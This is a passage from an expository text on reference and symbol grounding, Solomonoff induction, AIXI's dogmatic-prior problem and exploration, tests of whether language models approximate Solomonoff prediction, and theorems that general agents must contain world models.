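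Lewis himself proposes *natural properties* rather than causation. These properties mark real similarities and differences in the world. Green things form a more natural class than *grue* things, which are either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis can refer to the scattered object made up of his coffee, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but it is a poor candidate for what an ordinary word means. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making people's theories true and giving their words natural referents.

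On this account, "hydrogen" refers to hydrogen and the program's theory is false, as long as parts 1 and 2 have nothing natural in common that parts 3 and 4 lack. If parts 1 and 2 were the only ones that contained nitrogen, and the program believed nothing else about "hydrogen", then nitrogen would be the better referent and the theory would be true. The more the program believes about "hydrogen", the less likely it is that another substance would be the better referent.

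Button objects that we lack a clear account of what makes one property more natural than another, and that nothing guarantees a single best interpretation. The second point troubles Lewis less because he accepts a moderate amount of indeterminacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a more basic objection, that people who rank properties by naturalness mistake their own interests for a feature of the world. Van Fraassen thinks Putnam's argument is clearly right but denies that anyone needs metaphysical postulates to avoid the consequences Lewis fears.

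Putnam did not conclude that words lack determinate reference. He rejected the idea that a language could be fully usable and still need an interpretation. On his account, understanding a language means having mastered its procedures for verifying sentences, and for someone who understands English it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats. He came to identify truth with ideal justification, but gave up this view around 1990, according to *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* (2018). Later, in *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he maintained that the argument contained no error but that some of the assumptions behind it, nearly universal in philosophy since Descartes, had to be abandoned.

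### Can symbols get their meaning from other symbols?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. A computer that only manipulates symbols seems to be in the same position, even if its answers make sense to the people who read them.

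Harnad proposed that a basic set of symbols should get its meaning from the ability to recognise things through the senses. A system would learn to tell horses from other animals by features of its sensory input, and attach the symbol "horse" to that ability. It could then combine symbols to form new meanings. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after reading that it is a horse with stripes. Lewis's detective needs a stock of words that already refer to things, and grounding symbols in this way would supply it.

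Grounding in Harnad's sense gives symbols meaning, which is different from correcting beliefs. The crack program might learn to recognise cracks from camera images. If someone then unplugged the camera, "crack" could still mean crack, but images could no longer correct the program's beliefs about new cracks.

In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport (2002) defends the opposite view, that relations among symbols are enough for understanding. His example is Cassie, a computer program whose mind is a network of linked concepts. When another agent, Oscar, says that something is round, Cassie connects his word to her own concept of roundness. When she learns that round things have curved surfaces, she adds another link, and the concept gains meaning. The network can also contain sensory images, but because these are inside the system too, the relation between a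 word and its image is another relation among Cassie's symbols.

Rapaport also gives a regress argument. People often understand one domain by comparing it with another that they already understand. This cannot go on forever, so they must understand some domain from the inside, by knowing how to work with its symbols. Harnad would take the dictionary case to show that this isn't understanding, whereas Rapaport thinks that understanding consists in a sufficiently rich set of internal connections.

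To show how much structure alone can do, Rapaport cites Rudolf Carnap's example of a railway map. Even without names, a station can be identifiable as, say, the only one where five lines meet. He also quotes the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who claim that if every term in a very large knowledge base were renamed G001, G002 and so on, people could still work out the original names "using our knowledge of the world". But that knowledge comes from outside the knowledge base. The railway example also assumes that the lines stand for railways. If they could stand for any relation, the same map would fit many other things, which is how Putnam's unintended interpretations arise.

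Rapaport distinguishes explaining how a mind understands from verifying that its thoughts correspond to the world. He does not claim that internal relations make beliefs accurate. Cassie has no access to the relation between her word "round" and a round object. Oscar can say what her word refers to, but he does so using his own representations of Cassie and the object.

### A mind whose beliefs fit all its evidence

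Suppose the crack program's beliefs are coherent and it forecasts every test result correctly. It still believes that parts crack exactly when they contain hydrogen, which is false because the world is as the hydrogen table describes. How a philosopher should judge the program depends partly on whether anyone could detect the mistake.

Suppose a laboratory across town could measure hydrogen, but the factory never asks it to. Under BonJour's 1985 theory, the program's belief can be justified and still false. Neurath's sorting machine accepts anyone's reports, so the laboratory's measurements would reveal a contradiction. Putnam can also call the belief false, because an ideal theory must survive more than the evidence one program has. The belief's truth value in Wang's system would stay high because it summarises only the program's own experience.

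If no possible measurement could reveal hydrogen, the same philosophers disagree. Lewis must say that the belief is false and accept that there are some errors no inquiry could ever detect. Neurath must let the belief stand, because no report would ever contradict it. Putnam's position in 1980 implies that if the rest of the program's theory is ideal, there is no intelligible sense in which it is false. The drawback of Putnam's answer is that it makes the truth about hydrogen depend on what inquirers could find out, while Lewis's allows an error that would never make a forecast wrong.

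Harnad and Rapaport disagree about whether the program has beliefs about hydrogen at all. If it had no senses and had learned everything from text, Harnad would have to say that its sentences meant nothing to the program and were false only as the engineers read them. Rapaport would have to say that even then the program could understand its sentences perfectly well, though someone able to compare them with the parts would have to judge their accuracy.

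The program may be unable to tell from its own records whether anyone could detect its mistake. Its theory might include the claim that hydrogen is undetectable. That claim could be false and still fit everything else the program believes.

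## Would a perfect learner with unlimited computing power come to know the world?

A learner can fail because its hypotheses leave out the truth. When the Gödel machine's axioms allowed only cracking rates of 60% and 90%, no amount of testing could teach it that the rate was 20%. In 1960, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. If some program could have produced the data, the method eventually predicts almost as well as someone who knew that program. This guarantee holds for a learner that only watches but fails for one that acts, because its actions determine which of its mistakes it can discover.

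### Weighing every program

In *Solomonoff induction*, each hypothesis is a program that reads the results so far and gives a probability for the next one. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, gives program $i$ the weight

$$w_i = 2^{-|R_i|} \, S_i$$

where $|R_i|$ is the program's length in bits and $S_i$ is the probability it gave to all the results so far. The learner's forecast is the average of the programs' forecasts, in proportion to their weights. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and poor forecasts then reduce the weight further.

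Suppose every fifth part cracks because one slot in the furnace tray runs cold. Program A gives each part a 20% chance of cracking, whatever happened before, and is 10 bits long. Program B predicts with certainty that every fifth part will crack and the others will hold, and is 20 bits long. (Real programs would be longer.)

| Parts tested | Weight of A | Weight of B | Which program leads |
|---|---|---|---|
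| 0 | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-20}$ | A, by 1,024 to 1 |
| 10 | $2^{-17.2}$ | $2^{-20}$ | A, by 7 to 1 |
| 20 | $2^{-24.4}$ | $2^{-20}$ | B, by 22 to 1 |
| 40 | $2^{-38.9}$ | $2^{-20}$ | B, by 480,000 to 1 |

The learner starts with a strong preference for A, the simpler program. But A loses weight with every part because it is never certain of the result, while B loses none. After 20 parts, B's better forecasts have made up for its extra length.

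### How much error the learner can make

Solomonoff calls his method *complete*, meaning that it will eventually find any regularity in the data that is useful for prediction. Let $P$ be the process that really generates the results, $k$ the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and $d_m$ the difference between the learner's probability for result $m$ and the true one. Then, however many results arrive,

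$$E_P\left[\sum_{m} d_m^2\right] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, k \ln 2 \;\approx\; 0.35\,k$$

The true process is one of the hypotheses, with a starting weight of about $2^{-k}$. The learner therefore gives any series of results at least $2^{-k}$ times its true probability, so its total log loss is at most $k$ bits higher than if it had forecast with the true probabilities. A forecast that is off by $d$ adds at least $2.9d^2$ bits to this excess on average, which limits the total squared error to about $0.35k$.

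If 100 bits are enough to describe how parts crack, the bound is about 35. Even in an endless series of tests, the learner would on average make fewer than 3,500 forecasts off by ten percentage points or more. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, so a long run of good forecasts doesn't guarantee that the next one will be good.

The result assumes that a program can describe the true process and that the learner has unlimited computing power. The process can still be random. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the learner comes to know the probabilities of outcomes, not every outcome in advance. But the first assumption fails for a world that contains the learner, which is why embedded agents need a reflective oracle.

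The bound also doesn't remove underdetermination. If two programs always give the same forecasts, no data can change the ratio of their weights. This doesn't matter for a learner that only predicts, because its forecast is the same whichever program is right.

### Why no computer can run it

To find the weights exactly, the learner would have to run every program, including some that never finish. Solomonoff gives the example of a short loop that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one, stopping when the result is 4 or less. The loop had stopped for every starting number up to sixty million, but nobody knew whether it always would. A computer that ends such programs early may miss the best one.

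No cleverer method could avoid this. For any forecaster that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each digit is the one the forecaster considers less likely. The forecaster's probabilities will be off by at least a half every time. Yet a short program can produce the sequence by running the forecaster and outputting the opposite digit, so a complete method would have to learn it. Therefore no complete method is computable. The sequence resembles Wolpert's question that a device must answer wrongly, except that here another program builds the sequence from the forecaster's predictions.

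Solomonoff thinks incomputability does little harm in practice. A longer search finds better programs, and although nobody can know how far the result is from the ideal, a forecaster rarely needs to. It needs an estimate of its future errors, which it can get by testing its programs on held-back data. He even considers incomputability desirable, because only an incomputable method is guaranteed to find every regularity if it searches long enough. In *MAIN Points of Algorithmic Probability* (1985), however, he had acknowledged that no one can put a useful upper limit on the error of a computable approximation. Held-back data can show how well a program predicts similar cases, but not whether the search has missed a better program.

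### Choosing the machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or equivalently on the *reference machine* that runs it. Someone has to choose this machine, and the choice sets the learner's prior.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows how much the choice of programming language can matter. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero. In an ordinary programming language, the program "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones for ever". But a language could have the switch from zeros to ones as a basic instruction, which would make the second program shorter. Neth calls a machine with such a language "gruesome", after the property grue that Lewis wanted to exclude as unnatural. A learner using it could expect a one next.

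The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on machine $U$. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV}$$

The constant $c_{UV}$ is roughly the length of a program that lets $U$ run programs written for $V$, and it does not depend on $x$. If that program takes 1,000 bits, changing machines raises the bound on total squared error by at most about 350, however long the data is. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the constant can be too large for any useful guarantee within a fixed time, but that the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible machine.

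Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine, but when he thought he had found one, he realized he "really didn't want it". A learner needs some information before it sees any data, and its designer can use the choice of machine to build in what people already know. Solomonoff compares a physician who draws on years of treating patients with one who goes strictly by the book to avoid bias. He would rather be treated by the first, though he would rather defend the second in court.

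Neth argues that the defences of the method conflict. Its supporters answer the worry about subjectivity by pointing out that learners with different machines converge as data accumulate, and the worry about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge, so learners that people could build might see the same data for ever and still disagree. This is a strong objection to calling the method a universal standard for science, but it matters less to someone who has good prior information and wants a good forecast.

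### From predicting to acting

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to an agent called AIXI in 2000. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses, called environments, are programs that give the probability of each observation and reward after any series of actions. AIXI starts by giving shorter programs more weight, updates the weights as results arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, counting distant rewards for less.

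*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AIXI's optimality as an average: no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score.

That score depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also examined Pareto optimality, which needs no weights. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least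 one. Every policy meets this standard, including AIXI's, because whenever a rival makes a different choice, some environment rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's.

An invariance theorem limits how much a bad choice of universal Turing machine can harm a predictor, but no such theorem holds for AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved this with a construction they call the *dogmatic prior*.

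### The dogmatic prior

Suppose an AIXI agent chooses between two alloys for each batch of parts, and its reward is the share of parts that hold. Only 20% hold with alloy A, while 95% would hold with alloy B. The agent should switch to B, but a hypothesis in its prior prevents it from switching.

Start with an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, called $\xi$, and the policy "always use A". Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent uses A. If the agent ever uses B, the reward in $\nu$ is zero from then on, whatever the agent does. The new prior combines the two:

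$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The designer chooses the small threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so $\nu$ has 99.0% of the total and $\xi$ has 0.99%. The mixture is a legitimate universal prior because every computable environment still has some weight.

| | Share of the weight | Expected reward if it keeps using A | Expected reward if it tries B |
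|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic hypothesis $\nu$ | 99.0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture $\xi$ | 0.99% | 0.20 | at most 1 |
| Combined | 100% | 0.20 | at most 0.0099 |

The agent keeps using A because 0.20 is more than 0.0099. It updates the weights after each new batch, but their shares stay the same because $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the result the same probability. After a million batches, the agent is still 99.0% sure that trying B would be a disaster. Leike and Hutter prove that the agent will follow the policy as long as it expects a reward above the threshold of 0.01.

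If an engineer forced the agent to make one batch with B and even a single part held, the weight of $\nu$ would drop to zero, because $\nu$ gives that result zero probability. The agent has unlimited computing power and a prior that includes the truth. It lacks only this result, and it doesn't try B because it calculates that the result isn't worth the risk.

The same machine would hardly affect a predictor. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run the ordinary machine's programs with a 7-bit translator, which would add at most 2.4 to the bound on a predictor's total squared error. For the agent, those 7 bits could reduce the reward from 0.95 to 0.20 forever. $\nu$ and $\xi$ disagree only about something the agent never does. A predictor can ignore such disagreements, but an agent can't, because it has to compare actions it has taken with actions it hasn't.

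The dogma can be any computable policy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each digit it guesses correctly, but its dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. If the agent cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because a threat about the distant future could not influence it. The problem also affects Bayesian agents with much smaller sets of hypotheses. One exception is an agent that becomes more patient over time in environments where it can always get back to any situation.

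Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machine behind this prior is unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose it. But no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the standard must still be chosen. The problem can also arise without a deliberately bad prior. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI does not come to act optimally in every computable environment. Early in its life an agent relies on its prior, and if the prior leads it to expect little from an action, it may never collect the evidence that would correct that expectation.

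### Complete knowledge of its own path

AIXI does learn one thing perfectly. Let $\pi$ be its own policy, $\mu$ the true environment and $h_t$ everything that has happened up to time $t$. If $V$ is the expected future reward, then with probability 1

$$V_\xi^{\pi}(h_t) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

The reward the agent expects from following its policy approaches the reward it would really get. In the example, the agent learns that 20% of parts made with A hold. Leike stresses that the agent generally does not learn the value of actions it doesn't take, because it receives no evidence about them. Knowledge that accurately predicts only the results of the agent's own actions is called *on-policy*.

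This makes precise the idea of knowledge that is complete only relative to experience. Wang's idealised system was complete relative to statements that someone had supplied, whereas AIXI's experience depends on its own choices, which depend on what it already believes. In Wang's hard case, a supplier misled the system by sending only sound parts to the rig. The dogmatic agent is misled without a supplier, because it selects its own evidence and never sees a part made with B.

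A self-improving system faces the same limit when it considers a rewrite of its code that it has never run. It may predict its current code's performance perfectly but be badly wrong about the rewrite, and more experience with the current code may not help.

### Exploration and its price

The remedy is to make the agent try things that it does not expect to pay. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this.

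- *BayesExp*, due to Tor Lattimore, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise acts like AIXI. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time. Finding out whether $\nu$ or $\xi$ is right would be worth about 0.08 bits, so the agent will try B once the threshold is low enough.
- *Thompson sampling* picks one environment at random according to the current weights, acts as if it were the true one for a while, and then picks again. In the example, about one pick in a hundred would ignore the threat.
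- *Knowledge-seeking agents* disregard reward and pursue only information. They can learn the value of actions they don't take, but they never use what they have learned to earn anything.

The average gap between BayesExp's expected reward and the best available shrinks to zero, whichever reference machine is used. Leike proved a similar result for Thompson sampling. A cruder method is to act at random a fixed fraction of the time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies this method to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts the value of its own actions, because an earlier proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal had relied on unjustified assumptions. With random exploration, the agent provably comes within some margin of optimal. The margin depends on the exploration rate, because the agent keeps losing some reward to random actions.

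Exploration can do much more harm if the environment contains traps, which are situations the agent cannot escape. If alloy B really does ruin the furnace for good, the dogmatic agent is right and the explorer loses all future reward by checking. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent that falls into a trap can also still meet the guarantee, because it is compared only with the best that is still possible. Once the furnace is ruined, every policy earns zero, so the agent counts as optimal.

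Leike found a stronger guarantee for environments in which an agent can recover from any mistake. In these environments, the total reward that Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step approaches zero. But an agent cannot learn from experience alone whether it is in such an environment, because testing this might itself be a mistake it cannot recover from.

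### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Solomonoff induction solves this task in the ideal case, and researchers disagree about whether language models approximate it. A model that approximated it closely would have a version of its guarantee for prediction, but an agent built on that model would still have only on-policy knowledge.

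In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei argue that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Their argument is based on compression. If a model gives a text the probability $S$, a standard coding method can store the text in about $-\log_2 S$ bits. Together with the model and a decoder, this code forms a program that prints the text. Solomonoff's probability for the text is a sum that includes all such programs, so their combined weight is a lower limit on it. Training improves the model's predictions, which shortens the codes and raises the limit.

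*Proof idea* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can act as a universal machine with limited program length, time and memory if it runs repeatedly on its own output. Bayesian learning over the network's weights would then be a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. This supports the comparison for an ideal training method, but ordinary training is not exactly Bayesian.

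Zenil and colleagues reply to Wan and Mei that a rising lower limit may still be far below the true value, because the programs it leaves out could have most of the weight. They note that a later version of the argument explicitly assumes that the limit is close to the true value. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* also finds no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction, but treats the idea as a useful starting point.

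Zenil and colleagues also tested the claim on 26 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They replaced the set of all programs with 177,591 simple ones that produce sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. These include programs that repeat a single digit, repeat a pattern, or compute each digit from the previous one or two. The shortest program takes 3.58 bits to describe and the longest 20.43, so the shortest has about 117,000 times the weight of the longest. For this set, a computer can calculate the ideal mixture exactly.

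The test relies on the property behind Solomonoff's error bound, that a mixture can never do much worse than any of its members. Zenil and colleagues used the KT code, a standard method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared, ignoring the order. A mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 0.10 can do at most $\log_2(1/0.10) = 3.32$ bits worse than the code on any sequence. Their reference mixture did 3.316 bits worse. They then showed each language model sequences of digits and recorded the probabilities it gave for the next digit.

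| Predictor | Bits behind the KT code on its worst sequence of 24 digits |
|---|---|
| Limit for a mixture with the code at weight 0.10 | 3.32 |
| Best language model | 4.5 |
| Median language model | 36.5 |
| Worst language model | 128 |

On its worst sequence, the median model gave each digit that appeared, on average, only about a third of the probability that the KT code gave it. No model stayed within the limit. Zenil and colleagues also tested whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs could produce the models' forecasts. They rejected this possibility in 80 of 91 tests. In the other 11, the models' answers varied too much between repeated readings to decide.

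The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Every program in the set is deterministic, but a model trained on ordinary text should give some probability to sequences that none of them would produce. The 3.32-bit limit also depends on giving the KT code a weight of 0.10. By the invariance theorem, a Solomonoff predictor on another machine might give it a much smaller weight and fall further behind before the gap stopped growing.

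A better test is therefore whether the gap stops growing. Zenil and colleagues extended some sequences to 256 digits. The gaps of the three models closest to the limit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as the gap of a mixture with a smaller weight on the code would. The gaps of three others kept growing. That counts against those three, although 256 digits cannot show that their gaps would never level off.

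Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that predict digits in this format. They counted only the probability a model gave to the three digits and discarded the rest, which was up to 83% of the total in one case. The three models that settled were also the ones with the most probability discarded. Model size had no clear effect. On a scale where 0 matches the ideal mixture and 1 matches the KT code, larger models scored closer to 0 in one family and further from it in another. Putting a space after each digit changed one 12-billion-parameter model's score from 2.47 to −1.74, a larger change than either family showed across its range of sizes.

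## Does success in the world require an accurate model of it?

Some tasks require no model, since a doorstop can hold a door open without representing anything. But an agent that can achieve many different goals, each involving many steps, needs accurate information about how its environment responds to its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved this for a simple class of environments in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and calculated how accurate the information must be. Their proof measures success in the environment itself, so an agent that only meets its own standard of success may still have a false model.

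### The good regulator theorem

The best-known earlier result comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that designing a controller requires building a model, which engineers had treated as one option among many. They thought their theorem also showed that a brain must model its environment to keep the organism alive efficiently.

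In their setup, the system is in some state $S$, the regulator makes a response $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if two outcomes are equally common. Suppose a furnace controller chooses how long to heat thin and thick parts.

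| Part | Short heating | Long heating | Very long heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | good | brittle | brittle |
| Thick | soft | good | brittle |

A controller that heats thin parts briefly and thick parts for longer always produces good parts, so the entropy is zero.

The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$. Suppose a controller varies its treatment of thick parts, so that some come out soft and others good. It could make the outcomes less varied by producing more of whichever of the two is already more common across all parts. An optimal controller therefore never produces different outcomes from the same kind of part. It may still alternate between heating times that have the same effect, but the simplest optimal controller uses only one of them for each kind of part.

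This is much weaker than the title suggests. A "model" here is any rule that assigns one response to each state, even if the response is always the same. A controller that heats every part for a very long time qualifies, even though it ignores thickness. It also counts as successful, because every part comes out brittle and the entropy is zero. A comment on the Alignment Forum gives a similar example, in which a regulator does nothing and the streets are always full of garbage. A reply points out that the designer can define the outcome so that lower entropy corresponds to higher value. The regulator that does nothing would then no longer count as successful, but a constant response would still count as a model.

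Thobani (2024) concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition is too permissive for the theorem to be any evidence that agents need internal models. This seems right about the 1970 proof, which also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly.

### When a regulator needs a substantial model

John Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator receives information at two times, and must store what it will need from the first batch until the second arrives. Suppose an inspector measures a part in the morning, writes a note and discards the measurements. In the afternoon, a customer's order determines what the factory should do with the part. If every order were the same, the inspector could write only "heat briefly", but if the order could be anything, the note would have to include everything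 the measurements showed that might matter about the part.

Wentworth proves that the note must be equivalent to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the part's possible states after seeing the measurements. The result requires the regulator to act optimally and store as little as possible. The possible orders must also be varied enough that at least one calls for different actions whenever two sets of measurements support different probabilities.

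In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues take a different approach that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some set of acceptable joint states and never leave that set. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensory input.

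Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies even to the doorstop. The doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere acceptable, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that some models are trivial and that an observer chooses how to interpret the agent. Their theorem is therefore true of every good regulator but doesn't show that a regulator knows much. Wentworth's version shows that a varied set of tasks can force an agent to keep detailed information, which is also the idea behind the 2025 theorem.

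### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$. The agent can eventually reach any state from any other, which rules out traps such as a permanently ruined furnace. A *world model* here is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

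The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and it can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*, $n$. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.5$, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that an ideal agent would achieve 80% of the time.

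The proof uses pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose an agent must harden 50 parts at 900 °C, one after another. It succeeds if it first presses a green button and at most $k$ parts crack, or if it first presses a red button and more than $k$ crack. It has to treat the parts the same way in both cases, so it should press the button for the more likely result. Suppose 20% of parts crack at this temperature.

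| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ cracks | Chance of more than $k$ cracks | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 95% | red |
| 9 | 44% | 56% | red |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | green |
| 15 | 97% | 3% | green |

An ideal agent switches from red to green when $k$ reaches 10. Dividing 10 by the 50 parts gives the correct cracking rate of 20%. An observer can repeat this procedure for every state, action and outcome, and so recover the full set of transition probabilities without looking inside the agent.

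The procedure also works on an imperfect agent. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may press the worse button as long as that button's chance of success is at least half the other's. The switch could then come at 9, 10 or 11, which would give an estimate between 18% and 22%.

An agent needs more than on-policy knowledge to meet the theorem's conditions, because it must be competent at goals involving every action. The agent in the previous section that refused to try alloy B could predict the results of alloy A perfectly, but it would fail at goals that required B.

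### How accurate the model must be

If $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, its error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The 50 trials correspond to a depth of 101, because each trial adds two sub-goals and pressing the button adds one more, so a goal of depth $n$ allows $(n-1)/2$ trials. The proportion of cracks in that many trials has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2P(1-P)/(n-1)}$. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a result falls far from its average, shows that the agent must switch within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the expected number of cracks. Multiplying this factor by the standard deviation gives the bound.

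For $n = 101$, the largest possible errors are:

| True probability | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

The bound can be loose. With a probability of 0.2 and $\delta = 0.5$, it allows an error of 8 percentage points, while the exact calculation above limits the error to 2.

For a probability of 0.01, even the smaller limit is larger than the probability. If 1% of parts crack, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 will. An ideal agent therefore presses green even when $k$ is zero, just as it would if parts never cracked, so the procedure gives an estimate of zero in both cases. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect performance may not need to learn some rare transitions. This matters when a rare transition has serious consequences, as a furnace explosion would.

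Longer goals require a more accurate model, even for an agent that usually fails. If an agent achieves goals of depth 10,001 only a tenth as often as an ideal agent would, its model's error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 can be at most about 0.02.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then used the agents' choices to estimate the transition probabilities. The table gives the average error over ten agents for each amount of training.

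| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the better-trained agents. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work in practice.

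However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents without an explicit model develop one. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference. The remaining error probably came mostly from mistakes in the agents' own models, which further questions could not remove.

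### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even an ideal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about any transition probability. It only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. If parts are equally likely to crack at 850 °C and 900 °C, either temperature is an ideal choice, whether the cracking rate is 1% or 99%.

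Goals with several steps are different because the agent must compare combinations of events. The choice between "at most 10 cracks" and "more than 10 cracks" depends on how likely a crack is, not just on which temperature makes cracks less likely.

### Changed conditions and hidden situations

An agent that performs well in one environment may not know why things there occur together. Suppose half of a factory's rusty parts are cracked, compared with 10% of the others. Rust might be causing the cracks, or the cracks might be letting in water that causes rust. A program that inspects parts can use rust as a warning sign of cracks without knowing which explanation is right.

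The difference matters if the factory starts sealing parts in oil so that none can rust. The cracking rate should then fall to 10% if rust was causing the cracks, but stay at 20% if the cracks were causing the rust. A program that makes the right forecast after such changes must have information about the direction of cause and effect.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. For almost all decision tasks, if an agent makes ideal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct the relevant causal relations and their probabilities from those decisions. If the agent does slightly worse than an ideal one, the reconstruction contains small errors and may miss weak causes. The proof assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, as in forecasting and classification,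 and that the agent adapts to each change as though it knew what had changed.

Real agents often have to infer hidden conditions from their own experience. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study such agents in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* and prove that if two situations look the same but require different actions, an agent that performs nearly ideally in both must have different memories in each. Different memories alone don't amount to a full world model, but an observer can recover the local transition probabilities if the memory also contains enough information to predict the agent's success at a suitable range of test goals.

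To test this, Yamin and colleagues built a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its target is up or down, but not whether its "up" and "down" controls have been swapped. An agent that guessed would succeed half the time.

An agent without memory reached the target in 19% of trials. It often hesitated at the fork because it had learned conflicting lessons from normal and swapped controls. An agent that could see its last few positions and actions succeeded in 88%, and two agents with longer-term memory succeeded in 75% and 78%. A similar agent that received the answer directly also succeeded in only 78%, so these scores may partly reflect difficulties in training.

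When the agents first arrived at the fork, their internal states contained no information about the controls, which they could get only by acting. After an agent with memory had tried one direction and returned, a simple classifier could identify the controls from its internal state at least 97% of the time.

### The world as its own model

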